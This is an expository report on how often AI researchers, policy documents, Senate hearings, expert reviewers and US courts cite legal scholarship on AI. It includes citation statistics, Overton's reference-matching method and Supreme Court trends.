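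These numbers may not hold for AI safety. The articles date from 2003, long before the field existed, and Harrison and Mashburn say they worry most about not accounting for subject matter. They expect courts and scholars to cite articles on criminal law or civil procedure more often than articles on legal history. Articles on AI safety could be cited often if lawsuits over AI multiply, because judges will have few precedents to rely on, or rarely if legislatures and agencies settle the main questions first. Most AI safety articles appeared in 2024 or later, so only in the mid-2030s will they have had the ten years that Harrison and Mashburn allowed. A lack of court citations today is therefore very weak evidence that an article has failed.

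### How the AI literatures cite one another

Citations can also show whether legal scholars and AI researchers use each other's work. So far, the larger studies have instead measured the divide within AI research between safety and ethics. Safety research concentrates on robustness, loss of control and catastrophic risk, and ethics research on fairness, accountability and present harms.

The study closest to a citation count is Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They collected 1,775 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from prominent laboratories and researchers. They then used a language model to rate how far each paper engaged with the other field, based on its text. About 75 percent of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Overall,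 95.4 percent of papers neither engaged seriously with the other field's positions nor combined the two fields' concerns.

Most papers that referred to the other field did so only in passing. About 25 percent of ethics papers and 40 percent of safety papers mentioned the other field, but roughly 85 percent of those still counted as disengaged. This resembles what Harrison and Mashburn found in law reviews. Some of the more serious references were hostile, and ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright.

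The exact percentages depend on the language model's judgment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of its classifications by hand and at first agreed with it only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed their scores where the explanations persuaded them, so the final agreement is less independent than it looks. But the gap between 95 percent and 5 percent is wide enough that many errors would not change the conclusion.

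Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured co-authorship rather than citations because they considered citations a noisy and imperfect sign of whether one researcher had absorbed another's ideas. Among 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same group.

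The division between people may be less sharp than that figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and half of the authors with at least two papers had work matching keywords from both fields. They also stress that a few people connect the two fields, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But most of that concentration would exist in any network with a few very prolific authors, because the figure was still 53 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

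*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the share of accepted papers on safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent over six years, overtaking the share on ethics. It also reports that none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities. A legislator's assistant who read only the safety papers would learn little about who suffers from biased systems.

None of these three studies examines law reviews, but two narrower studies give some idea of how computer scientists cite law. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) looked at research on explaining why AI systems produce particular results. When computer scientists in that area cited legal work, they overwhelmingly cited one article, *Accountable Algorithms*, and no other field's citations were so concentrated. The article appeared in a law review, but its lead author, Joshua Kroll, is a computer scientist. Computer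 scientists may therefore cite law often because many of them know the same article, even if they don't read law reviews.

*Four Years of FAccT* (2022) mapped the citations around 207 papers from a leading conference on fairness and accountability, and found a distinct group of papers about law, discrimination and rights. This is unsurprising, because fairness researchers can draw on decades of court decisions about discrimination. Safety researchers have much less law to work with. Nobody seems to have published a similar map for AI safety papers and law reviews, so the best evidence comes from individual papers.

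### One reference list, sorted

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, the 2026 paper on using law to guide how AI systems behave, is a useful example because its 17 authors include law professors, philosophers and computer scientists. They wrote it for AI researchers and added a glossary of terms such as "tort" and "precedent". The first 296 entries in its alphabetical reference list, from Abbott to Raz, divide as follows.

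| Type of source | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical conferences and journals | 69 | 23% |
| Preprints on arXiv | 56 | 19% |
| Law journals | 54 | 18% |
| Books and book chapters | 52 | 18% |
| Journals in other fields, such as economics and philosophy | 29 | 10% |
| Statutes, company documents, reports and other sources | 36 | 12% |

Technical papers and preprints make up 42 percent of the list, more than twice the share of law journals. Eight of the technical entries come from publications and meetings that serve both the technical and legal fields, such as the Symposium on Computer Science and Law, which Feigenbaum (2025) describes in *SoK* as the flagship conference of an emerging field. Counting those eight as law would raise the law journals' share only to 21 percent. Two of Kolt's articles were on arXiv while awaiting publication in law reviews, and the table counts them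 as law.

Of the 54 law journal articles, 34 are about AI, robots or automated decisions. The other 20 are mostly legal theory, including an 1897 essay by Oliver Wendell Holmes, and older work on subjects such as the internet. A paper for AI researchers can therefore draw on substantial legal scholarship, new and old.

Ten of the 34 articles on AI that the paper cites share at least one author with it. This is normal in a small field, and a survey that left out its authors' relevant work would be incomplete. But a self-citation is not evidence that an article has reached anyone new.

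At one point the paper lists ten works on regulating the companies and people who build and use AI, including Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans*, *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, and an article by Weil, without discussing what any of them proposes. Harrison and Mashburn, who distinguish between using an article and mentioning it, would probably have classed these as casual mentions.

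The survey makes fuller use of *Law-Following AI*. It discusses that paper's proposal that the law place duties on AI systems, and considers whether this would mean treating them as legal actors. It also describes a study by Luxi He and colleagues, who applied the methods that courts use to interpret statutes to the written principles that guide an AI system. O'Keefe co-wrote both *Law-Following AI* and the survey, and two of He's co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Peter Henderson, also worked on the survey, so in both cases the survey drew on ideas that its own contributors had helped develop.

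One reference list can't show how common this is. The authors set out to join law and alignment research, so they were bound to cite both, and their list isn't evidence of what other alignment researchers read. It also can't show whether any technical reader looked up the legal sources. A better test would be to count the law review articles cited in alignment papers with no lawyer among their authors, and read the passages that cite them.

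## What AI policy documents cite and whom lawmakers hear

Statutes rarely cite scholarship, but related reports, white papers and guidance sometimes do, so researchers can count those citations. Most of these counts use Overton, a commercial database of policy documents. They suggest that official documents seldom cite research and that documents about law cite it least, but they miss many law review articles and preprints. Researchers can also use lists of witnesses and expert reviewers to see who reaches lawmakers.

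### How Overton finds a citation

Overton's software gathers documents from the websites of governments, intergovernmental organisations such as the World Bank, think tanks and charities. The company counts almost anything written by or for policymakers as a policy document, including parliamentary transcripts and clinical guidelines. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2025 about 86 percent of the documents came from governments, and 40 percent came from the United States.

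Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?* explains how the company's software finds citations. The software splits a document into chunks, usually paragraphs, and gives each one points for features typical of a reference, such as italics, authors' names or the phrase "et al." If a chunk scores high enough, the software tries to pick out the title, source and year. It then searches for the work in Crossref, a registry where publishers record their articles and their permanent identifiers (DOIs). If a search result is similar enough to the chunk, Overton records a citation.

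Overton would rather miss a reference than record a wrong one. It aims to find at least 80 percent of references and for at least 98 percent of its matches to be correct. For most English-language sources citing journal articles, it reports finding 95 percent or more. But its software can't match a scholarly work missing from Crossref unless Overton has separately collected it as a policy document, as it might with a think-tank paper.

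Suppose a committee report mentions, in the middle of a sentence, the invented law professor's article on sealed copies. Overton's software can recognise a reference of this kind. If the law review never registered the article with Crossref, however, the search finds nothing and the professor's count stays at zero. (A reference to an invented article would find nothing either.)

### How much research governments cite

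Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, searched the policy documents that Overton had collected by June 2020 for citations to 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019. All of the publications had DOIs and appeared in Web of Science, a selective index of journals and conferences. The policy documents cited 3.9 percent of them at least once, and the rate varied widely by field.

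| Field | Share with at least one policy citation |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 12.34% |
| Life and earth sciences | 5.96% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 5.72% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.93% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.62% |

A publication in the social sciences or humanities was therefore about 13 times as likely to have a policy citation as one in mathematics or computer science. This is only weak evidence that officials prefer law professors to engineers on AI, because the social sciences include economics, which policy documents cite heavily, while much of mathematics and computer science has no obvious use to a government. The publications also date from before ChatGPT, when far fewer officials had to write about AI.

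Policy documents had cited 4.4 percent of journal articles but only 0.4 percent of conference papers. Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, so their papers are at a disadvantage in these counts, even those with DOIs.

Policy citations also take years to accumulate. By June 2020, policy documents had cited 6.47 percent of the publications from 2010 but only 0.78 percent of those from 2019. *Overton* (Szomszor and Adie, 2022) found that the average work cited in a policy document was about ten years old. A low count today is therefore weak evidence of how often policy documents will eventually cite recent articles on AI safety.

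Murat and colleagues counted how many policy documents cited any research. Of 17.5 million documents, 7.7 percent contained at least one scholarly reference that Overton could find. The rate was 4.7 percent for governments, 20.9 percent for intergovernmental organisations and 31.0 percent for think tanks. Documents on legal topics had the lowest rate of the six broad topic groups in the study, and documents on law and politics were more likely to cite other policy documents than research.

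The overall rate was higher in June 2020, when Overton had found scientific references in about 14.5 percent of its documents. Murat and colleagues suggest that it may have fallen because Overton has been adding large numbers of government documents that cite nothing, though officials may also have become less interested in research. A trend in these figures can therefore reflect what the company collects as much as what officials read.

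A few long reports contain most of the references to research. Szomszor and Adie calculated that 4.4 percent of the files in the database held 89 percent of them. An author's chance of being cited may therefore depend on these reports and the people who write them.

Government documents mostly cite other government documents. In *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*, Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026) examined 1.2 million government documents that cited at least one source. About 52 percent cited only policy sources, 24 percent cited only scholarly works, and 24 percent cited both. Government agencies wrote 80 percent of the policy sources, and think tanks and similar bodies wrote 9 percent. A law professor's proposal may therefore be more likely to reach a second government if it appears in one government's report than if it appears only in a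 think-tank paper.

Szomszor and Adie found a moderate correlation between such counts and what British researchers told their funders about the policy effects of 67,702 publicly funded projects. It was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The result warrants some caution, because Adie works for Overton and researchers have a reason to exaggerate their own influence. United Nations University staff who traced their institution's work through Overton describe the results in *Following research into the halls of power* as reach and uptake, not as proof that the work changed a decision.

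### Citations in documents about AI

Two studies used Overton to look at AI policy in particular. Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024), in *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, found that the number of AI policy documents had risen substantially since 2018, led by the United States, the European Union and intergovernmental organisations. These documents mostly cited research from journals such as *Nature* and *Science* that have a high impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's recent articles are cited.

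*Nature* and *Science* would do well in this kind of study whatever officials thought of them, because their articles are in Crossref and many competing sources are not. Officials may well also trust famous journals more than obscure ones. Documents on AI also discuss medicine, climate and employment, so some of the cited articles may have little to do with AI. The finding is better evidence of which journals stand out among the citations Overton records than of where officials get ideas for regulating frontier models.

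*How does scientific research influence policymaking?* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines how research articles reach AI policy documents. The researchers collected 9,963 documents and more than 1.6 million links to research. They sorted the links by whether the document cited the article directly or through another policy document, and by whether one link or several connected the two. They took several links as a sign of stronger influence.

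Suppose a report from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, cites the invented professor's article, and a ministry's AI strategy cites the OECD report. The strategy then has an indirect link to the article. If the strategy also cites a parliamentary study that cites the article, this second indirect link reinforces the first.

About 6 percent of the links were direct and about 94 percent were indirect. Both groups were split roughly evenly between single and multiple connections. Cao and colleagues concluded that indirect influence is an important mechanism and that intergovernmental organisations are key intermediaries. Documents from those organisations and from the EU tended to have indirect and reinforced links, while those from some national governments, such as Spain's and Singapore's, were more likely to cite research directly.

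The 94 percent figure probably exaggerates how much influence passes through intermediaries. If the OECD report has 300 scholarly references, a ministry that cites it once is credited with 300 indirect links, even if the ministry wanted a single statistic and nobody there read the footnotes. The conclusion about intermediaries is more useful because officials are known to cite other official documents more often than research. An article cited in a widely used international report therefore has a chance of reaching other policy documents through it.

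Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, found that intergovernmental organisations had directly cited only 0.71 percent of the papers published since 2015. Yet 93.3 percent of the papers were connected to those organisations' documents through chains of citations between papers. Authors can learn very little from finding such an indirect connection, since almost every paper has one.

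Asatani and colleagues also found that a paper's chance of being cited in policy documents depended heavily on its authors' records. The chance was above 10 percent when at least one co-author already had eight or more papers with policy citations. In climate modelling, the researchers paired papers by the most influential scientists with papers by others on nearly the same subject. Intergovernmental organisations had cited 50.1 percent of the influential scientists' papers and 28.1 percent of the others. Part of the gap may be due to differences in quality, which matching by subject doesn't remove. But more than 40 percent of the 100 most influential climate modellers had written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, so many of them helped write the kind of report that cites their work.

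Policy citations were less concentrated in AI than in climate science. In climate modelling, 0.62 percent of the authors with policy citations accounted for 30 percent of the cited work, while in data science and AI the same share came from 3.5 percent of them. The 300 most influential authors in AI also had no clear core of people who wrote together. A newcomer therefore had a better chance of being cited in policy documents in AI than in climate science, at least until 2023, when the data end. Governments and the UN have since set up expert panels on AI, which may create an inner circle like the one in climate science.

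### Why law reviews and preprints go missing

Many law reviews still don't give their articles DOIs, according to HeinOnline's *Building the Future of Legal Scholarship* (2026). HeinOnline sells a database of law journals and helps law reviews register DOIs, so it has an interest in describing a problem, but Valeri Craigle, a University of Utah law librarian it interviewed, explains the causes convincingly. She said that law reviews "don't see themselves as publishers" and leave distribution and archiving to others. DOIs cost money, and student editors who already check every footnote are reluctant to take on another task. Other librarians kept telling Craigle, mistakenly, that HeinOnline must already be registering DOIs for law reviews.

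The Utah Law Review changed its online system more than once between 2009 and 2017, and every pre-2017 link to its articles is now broken. The journal has now adopted DOIs, but the broken links still affect readers as well as databases. A legislator's assistant who follows an old footnote to the journal's website will not find the article.

Preprints have a different problem. arXiv does issue DOIs, but it registers them with DataCite, a separate registry from Crossref, where Overton's software searches. Three examples show what should happen as a result:

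- Murat and colleagues posted their study on arXiv and also published it in a journal that gave it a second DOI. A ministry that cites the preprint will probably still add to the study's count, because Overton can find the journal version under the same title.
- Hernandez Delgado's critique of *Law-Following AI* is on arXiv. Unless a registered journal or conference has also published it, Overton's search of Crossref should miss any citation of it.
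- *Law-Following AI* itself appeared in the *Fordham Law Review*. Even if the journal has not registered it, Overton could match a citation to a draft on SSRN, because SSRN registers its papers with Crossref.

These predictions are based on the company's February 2024 description of its method, and a search of the database could prove them wrong. Overton now also uses publication data from OpenAlex, a free research catalogue that covers more than Crossref, so the gap may have narrowed.

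Missing preprints could affect the results for AI more than for most subjects. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025) counted 6,252 American publications on AI and policy in Web of Science from 2015 to 2024, of which 2,363 (38 percent) cited at least one arXiv preprint. Nobody seems to have measured whether officials who write about AI rely on preprints nearly as much as academics do. If they do, Overton could be missing a substantial part of what they cite.

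The problem extends beyond the United States. *Measuring Bibliometric Coverage of German Law Journals* found that Web of Science and Scopus, the two main commercial indexes, covered hardly any of the 51 German law journals in its sample. OpenAlex contained 32 of them but almost none of their citation data.

Overton does include some legal scholarship. Szomszor and Adie list law among the subjects with enough cited articles for statistical comparison, at least 250 a year, throughout 2000 to 2020. These articles must come from journals that do register DOIs, so Overton probably makes student-edited American law reviews look less influential than they are.

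Anyone tracing a particular law review article can partly avoid the problem by searching the full text of Overton's documents for the article's title or its author's name, which requires no DOI. Staff at the United Nations University used the same method to search for their institutes' names after finding that some institutes were missing from OpenAlex. Such a search would still miss an official who used the idea without naming the article or its author.

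### Witnesses before the Senate

Legislators also hear ideas directly at hearings, and the records list who spoke. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses spoke for about 15 hours in total. They are grouped below by main position.

| Main position | Witnesses |
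|---|---|
| Executive at a technology company | 8 |
| Former board member or employee of an AI company, at the final hearing | 4 |
| AI researcher with a university post | 3 |
| Executive in news or broadcasting, or head of a trade association | 3 |
| Law professor | 1 |
| Journalism professor | 1 |
| State election official | 1 |

The one law professor was Woodrow Hartzog of Boston University. He wasn't the only witness with legal training, since Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had been the company's general counsel. But Smith was there to speak for Microsoft. The numbers partly reflect the subjects that the senators chose, because one hearing was about journalism, another about election deepfakes and a third about the views of industry insiders. (Leach's text gives the industry's share as ten of sixteen participants, which doesn't fit the total of 21. Leach also classes two of the AI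 researchers, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as belonging to both academia and industry.)

Leach argues that senators adopted the companies' view of AI, including the belief that nobody can stop its development. Some of the examples are persuasive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems couldn't do so. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed the same two goals among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification.

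Other examples are weaker. Leach quotes an NVIDIA executive who said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker can't have borrowed the image from the executive. Politicians may share a company's view because it is common or because they already held it. To show that witnesses changed senators' minds, a researcher would need to know what the senators thought beforehand.

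At one of the hearings, legal scholarship reached senators secondhand. Rijul Gupta, the head of a company that detects deepfakes, praised a book by "a Columbia law professor, Dr. Bradford", which compares the Chinese, European and American approaches to regulating technology. Gupta used it to warn the senators against copying China. Anu Bradford wasn't a witness, so Gupta chose which of the book's ideas the senators heard. Gupta didn't give the book's title, so Overton's software would probably not have found the reference in a transcript.

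### Experts behind a report and a code

Legal scholars had a larger part in California's work on frontier AI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former law professor and state supreme court judge, was one of three leaders of the state working group that received comments from LawAI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came out before the state passed its law on frontier models, and it lists the people who reviewed its March 2025 draft.

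Seven of the first 23 reviewers in the alphabetical list, from Markus Anderljung to Helen Toner, have a law school among their affiliations. They include Peter Salib, who wrote *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, and Mark Geistfeld, who is helping to draft the American Law Institute's principles on liability for AI. Another six worked in university computing departments or at an AI institute. None of the 23 is listed under an AI company, although some had worked for one or sat on its board.

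This differs sharply from the Senate hearings, probably in large part because the two processes serve different purposes. Senators hold hearings partly to question powerful companies in public, whereas a working group led by academics wants detailed comments on a long text and knows whom to ask. Reviewing a draft also gives a scholar a better chance to change its wording than five minutes of testimony does. The list of reviewers doesn't show what they suggested or whether the working group agreed.

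The European Commission appointed 13 experts in 2024 to chair or vice-chair the groups that drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Two were law professors, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, and both worked on the copyright rules. Two AI researchers, Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, and a former member of the European Parliament, Marietje Schaake, chaired the three groups dealing with the most serious risks. Legal scholars could still contribute to the safety rules without holding one of these posts, as LawAI's director did by advising the EU's AI Office.

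## How often courts use legal scholarship

American judges usually name their sources, so researchers can search large numbers of opinions for citations to law journals. Most opinions cite none. Across state and federal courts, the share of opinions citing a law journal was the same in 2018 as in 1945, but it has risen in the federal courts of appeals and, more recently, at the US Supreme Court. These counts cover only the United States, and European courts cite differently.

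### State and federal courts since 1945

The longest count, *May It Please the Court* by the law librarian Detweiler (2020), covers 1945 to 2018. It gives the share of each year's reported opinions (those that courts select for publication) that cited at least one academic law journal. The share rose from 1.8 percent in 1945 to 4.9 percent in the mid-1970s, according to a review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend each other's work. It then fell for about two decades and stayed between 1.5 and 2 percent from the mid-1990s through 2018, when it was 1.8 percent.

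Schwartz and Petherbridge (2011) reached a more positive conclusion in *The Use of Legal Scholarship by the Federal Courts of Appeals*. They searched 296,098 reported opinions issued from 1950 to 2008 by these courts, which are one level below the Supreme Court. Of these opinions, 22,479, or 7.6 percent, cited at least one law journal article. The share in the last ten years was more than two and a half times the share in the first ten.

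Both studies found that citation of legal scholarship rose to a peak in the 1970s or early 1980s, fell, and then levelled off from the 1990s on. They differ on whether that later level is higher than the starting point, and the answer can depend on which courts a researcher includes. In an invented example, appeals courts issue 2,000 opinions in 1955 and 3 percent cite a law journal, while all other courts issue 40,000 and 2 percent do. Fifty years later, the appeals courts issue 5,000 opinions and 8 percent cite a journal, while the other courts still issue 40,000 but only 1 percent do. The appeals courts' rate has more than doubled, but the rate for all courts has fallen from 2.0 to 1.8 percent because the appeals courts write only a small share of the opinions.

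The starting year and the choice of journals also affect the measured trend. A 1998 study by Michael McClintock, which Schwartz and Petherbridge set out to challenge, reported that courts' use of legal scholarship had fallen by 47 percent in two decades. But its first period was 1975–76, close to the peak. It also counted only a list of leading journals, which courts now cite less often relative to other journals. By Detweiler's count, about 34 percent of the opinions that cited any law journal in 1970 cited Harvard's or Yale's, compared with about 14 percent in 2018. A study limited to famous journals would therefore have found a steeper decline than actually occurred.

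Detweiler offers two main reasons for the fall after the 1970s. First, the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw, which started in the middle of that decade, let judges search directly for earlier decisions that they might have previously found through an article. Law journals came into the databases later and more slowly. Second, professors at higher-ranked schools were moving from analyzing legal doctrine to work that drew on other disciplines, which judges found harder to use. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study shows how much of the fall each accounts for.

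Computer searches can miss citations. Schwartz and Petherbridge first searched Westlaw for journal abbreviations with the usual spaces, but Westlaw had removed the spaces from some citations, mostly in opinions from before about 1997. Their search missed many of the older citations, so a draft of their article reported that courts' use of scholarship had been rising for the past twenty years. The corrected search showed that use had been flat since about 1990, though it still showed a longer rise since the 1950s.

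The 7.6 percent figure also leaves out most appeals court decisions. Schwartz and Petherbridge cite a 2001 finding that these courts published less than 21 percent of their opinions, and they found that unpublished opinions almost never cite scholarship. Probably around 2 percent of all appeals decisions therefore cite an article. A decision in an appeal over an AI accident would be more likely to cite one, because the case would probably raise new legal questions, and judges tend to publish opinions that do.

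Whether a court cites scholarship on AI safety would also depend a good deal on which judge wrote the opinion. A relatively small group of judges made most of the citations that Schwartz and Petherbridge found. Circuits with more criminal appeals cited scholarship less often, other things being equal. An average over hundreds of thousands of opinions is a poor guide to whether one judge will cite scholarship in a lawsuit against an AI developer.

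### The Supreme Court's renewed interest

Brent Newton, a lawyer who now teaches at Penn State Dickinson Law, counted the law review articles cited in 1,961 U.S. Supreme Court opinions from 2001 to 2011. The justices cited an average of 0.52 articles per opinion, and cited at least one in 20.2 percent of the opinions. Newton shared some of the scepticism of Chief Justice John Roberts, who in 2011 mocked law reviews for publishing articles about Immanuel Kant's influence on the law of evidence in 18th-century Bulgaria.

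Expecting a further decline, Newton then updated the count with a student, May Hennessy, in *An unexpected shift to the right*. They looked at the 1,441 opinions from the 653 cases that the Court decided after full argument between October 2013 and June 2024. The justices cited at least one article in 34.0 percent of the opinions, and the average had nearly doubled to one article per opinion.

| Type of opinion, 2013–2024 | Opinions | Share citing an article | Conservative justices' share of the citations |
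|---|---|---|---|
| Majority or plurality | 653 | 27.6% | 73.2% |
| Concurring | 237 | 32.5% | 88.5% |
| Concurring in the judgment only | 116 | 40.5% | 93.6% |
| Dissenting, in full or in part | 435 | 42.8% | 59.0% |
| All | 1,441 | 34.0% | 72.5% |

Justices cite scholarship most often in concurrences and dissents, which don't bind lower courts. An article cited in a dissent may still affect the law if the Court later changes its position.

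Newton attributes most of the increase to conservative justices. They accounted for 72.5 percent of the citations, which is not much more than their share of the seats, which rose from 56 percent (five of nine) to 67 percent (six of nine) over the period. The figures for individual justices are better evidence. Clarence Thomas cited at least one article in 13.3 percent of his opinions in the first period and 43.9 percent in the second, going from one of the least frequent users of law reviews to the most frequent. Newton suggests that conservative scholars, some of them the justices' former clerks, may be publishing more work that these justices want to cite, or that justices who want to overrule precedents need other sources to rely on.

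*The U.S. Supreme Court's Increasing Use of Legal Scholarship* (Burnworth, 2026) found the same trend in 3,002 opinions from the 2005 to 2023 terms. The justices cited legal scholarship 13 times in the 2008 term, 176 times in 2017 and 199 times in 2022. The share of opinions with at least one such citation rose from 5 percent in the 2008 term to a high of 33.3 percent in the 2020 term.

Burnworth's highest figure for a single term is below Newton's average for eleven terms, so the two can't have counted in the same way. Burnworth searched Westlaw for abbreviations such as "L. Rev.", with a space, and may have had the same problem as Schwartz and Petherbridge, though this is a guess. The upward trend is much more reliable than either percentage.

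How often a court appears to use scholarship depends on whether a study counts sources or opinions. David Hricik and Victoria Salzmann, whose work Schwartz and Petherbridge discuss, examined everything the justices cited in the 2003–04 term. Of 3,998 sources, 108 were law review articles, or less than 3 percent. Newton's first study, which covered that term, found that about a fifth of opinions cited an article. Both figures are reasonable, because an opinion that cites one article and forty cases counts fully in Newton's percentage but adds only one article out of 41 sources to Hricik and Salzmann's count.

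The justices also cite a narrow range of journals and professors. Harvard's and Yale's journals each received about 10 percent of the citations in Burnworth's data, and Columbia's, in third place, received about 5 percent. The justices cited 921 law professors, 631 of them only once and only four of them twenty times or more. Burnworth links twelve of the thirteen they cited most to the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. The definition is broad. It covers anyone who has spoken at two of the society's events, apart from three well-known liberals whom Burnworth removed by hand, so some of the twelve may have spoken only because they enjoy debate.

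The cases in which the justices cited the most scholarship were about gun rights, religious liberty, university admissions and the powers of government agencies. In several of these, the justices wanted to know what the law had been a century or two ago, and historical articles could help. AI safety has no such history to research, so its scholars may gain less from the Court's new habit of citing scholarship than legal historians have. Articles on what agencies may do under existing statutes could be an exception.

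### What a citation does for a judge

A rising number of citations doesn't show whether scholarship changes decisions. *Why We Should not Care that Judicial Citations of Law Journal Articles are decreasing*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that it mostly doesn't. The post, which replies to a *New York Times* article on the decline in citations, argues that federal judges have usually formed firm views by the time they are appointed, and that an article defending the opposite view is unlikely to change them. Most citations, it argues, therefore support conclusions that the judges wanted to reach anyway.

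Thomas's record fits this argument fairly well. He had been on the Court since 1991 and was known for settled views, yet the share of his opinions that cited scholarship more than tripled. It seems more likely that he changed how he wrote opinions than that professors suddenly began changing his mind. Burnworth's two possible explanations also fit the argument: the justices may be citing scholars who share their politics, or using scholarship to make unpopular decisions look well supported. The argument also agrees with Harrison and Mashburn's finding that only 18 of 100 court citations used the cited author's reasoning.

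Even a judge who already favors a result may need scholarship to justify it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted the power of individual federal judges to block government policies nationwide. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the common law had no long tradition of such orders. She cited four articles by Samuel Bray, a law professor who had studied the history of these orders, eleven times in total. The majority might have reached the same result without Bray's work, but its argument would have been weaker.

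The other objection to reading much into citation counts is that they miss uncited influence. Judge Harry Edwards of the federal appeals court in Washington, one of the harshest critics of law reviews, said that he used legal scholarship without citing it and that citation studies always underestimate its usefulness. Edwards had no wish to flatter law professors, so his statement is good evidence that some uncited use occurs, but it doesn't show how much.

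The Volokh Conspiracy post goes further and treats uncited influence as the main kind. Its example is antitrust, the law against monopolies and cartels. Judges rarely cite academic articles on antitrust, but scholarship by economists and lawyers transformed the subject by persuading people who later became judges and officials. The example is strong, and it also shows how slowly this kind of influence can work. Law students who read about AI risk in 2024 will mostly become judges in the 2040s or later, if at all, and the basic rules for frontier models may be settled by then.

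Legal scholarship can reach judges faster through their law clerks. Justice Brett Kavanaugh said in 2023 that law review articles were "always required" in the binders of background material that his clerks prepare for each case. A clerk who took a seminar on AI liability can give a justice an article on the subject a year later.

### A judge consults a chatbot

Two well-documented encounters between the federal courts and scholarship on AI are about AI used in courts. Neither is about the control of dangerous models. In one, a judge considered using language models to interpret legal texts, and in the other, a committee considered when AI output should count as evidence. (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida lawsuit that raised the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech, comes closer to the concerns of AI safety.)

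In May 2024, the federal appeals court in Atlanta decided *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. An Alabama landscaper had installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's garden, a child was hurt on it, and the landscaper's insurer refused to pay for his legal defence. The policy covered landscaping, so the parties argued over whether the word included installing a trampoline. The court ruled for the insurer on a different ground, because the landscaper had said in his application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment.

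Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote a separate concurring opinion about the question the court had avoided. Dictionaries hadn't settled it for him, so he asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily meant and whether it could include installing an in-ground trampoline. ChatGPT and Google's chatbot both answered that it could. Newsom suggested that judges might consult language models alongside dictionaries to find a text's ordinary meaning, because the models learn from enormous amounts of everyday writing. He did not propose that chatbots decide cases, and he discussed risks including invented answers and lawyers trying different models until one gives the answer they want.

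The scholarship that Newsom cited included *Generative Interpretation*, a 2024 article in the *New York University Law Review* by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman. They argued that courts could use language models to estimate what the words of a contract mean. Arbel also co-wrote *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, so a federal appeals judge has cited a scholar of AI safety, but for an article about contracts. Newsom presented the idea as one that had occurred to him while he was working on the case, which suggests that the article supported the idea but was not its source. His concurrence did not change the result for the landscaper, who had already lost on the other ground.

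### Scholarship in the papers on Rule 707

The record is fuller for proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 because the committee that drafted it, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, publishes its working papers. The committee consists mainly of judges and practising lawyers. Its reporter, Daniel Capra, is a law professor at Fordham University who writes the memos that guide its discussions. Any rule the committee recommends must go through several other bodies, including the Supreme Court and then Congress, before taking effect.

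The committee wanted draft Rule 707 to cover machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. When an expert testifies, Rule 702 requires the side that called the expert to show that the testimony rests on enough data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The judge decides this before the jury hears the evidence, using a test known as *Daubert* after a 1993 Supreme Court case. But a police officer who ran a photograph through facial recognition software isn't an expert, and Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover the software's output. Rule 707 would have applied Rule 702's tests to such evidence wherever a person giving the same opinion would have had to meet them. It exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

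Capra's memo for the 7 May 2026 meeting, in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), has a section on recent articles with eight items. Only two come from student-edited law reviews, at Pepperdine and Mitchell Hamline. The others include two pieces from the legal news service Law360, a blog post, course materials for practising lawyers and part of a practice guide. A committee with a narrow technical problem apparently reads whatever addresses it, and pays less attention to a journal's prestige than the justices do.

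*Machines Like Me*, the 2024 Pepperdine article by Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, made two main proposals: that judges consider warning jurors that AI evidence is only as good as the method behind it, and that courts admit such evidence only when they can examine that method. Jurs and DeVito argued that a judge can't trace how a neural network gets from its input to its conclusion, so admitting the conclusion would mean accepting a result without checking the science, which *Daubert* forbids.

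The committee's draft note to the rule, a commentary meant to guide judges, includes versions of both ideas. It advises judges to consider telling jurors that machine output can be wrong, and it says courts should usually exclude output that nobody can explain. But it lets a party overcome the lack of an explanation with validation studies that show a low error rate, so it is less strict than Jurs and DeVito wanted.

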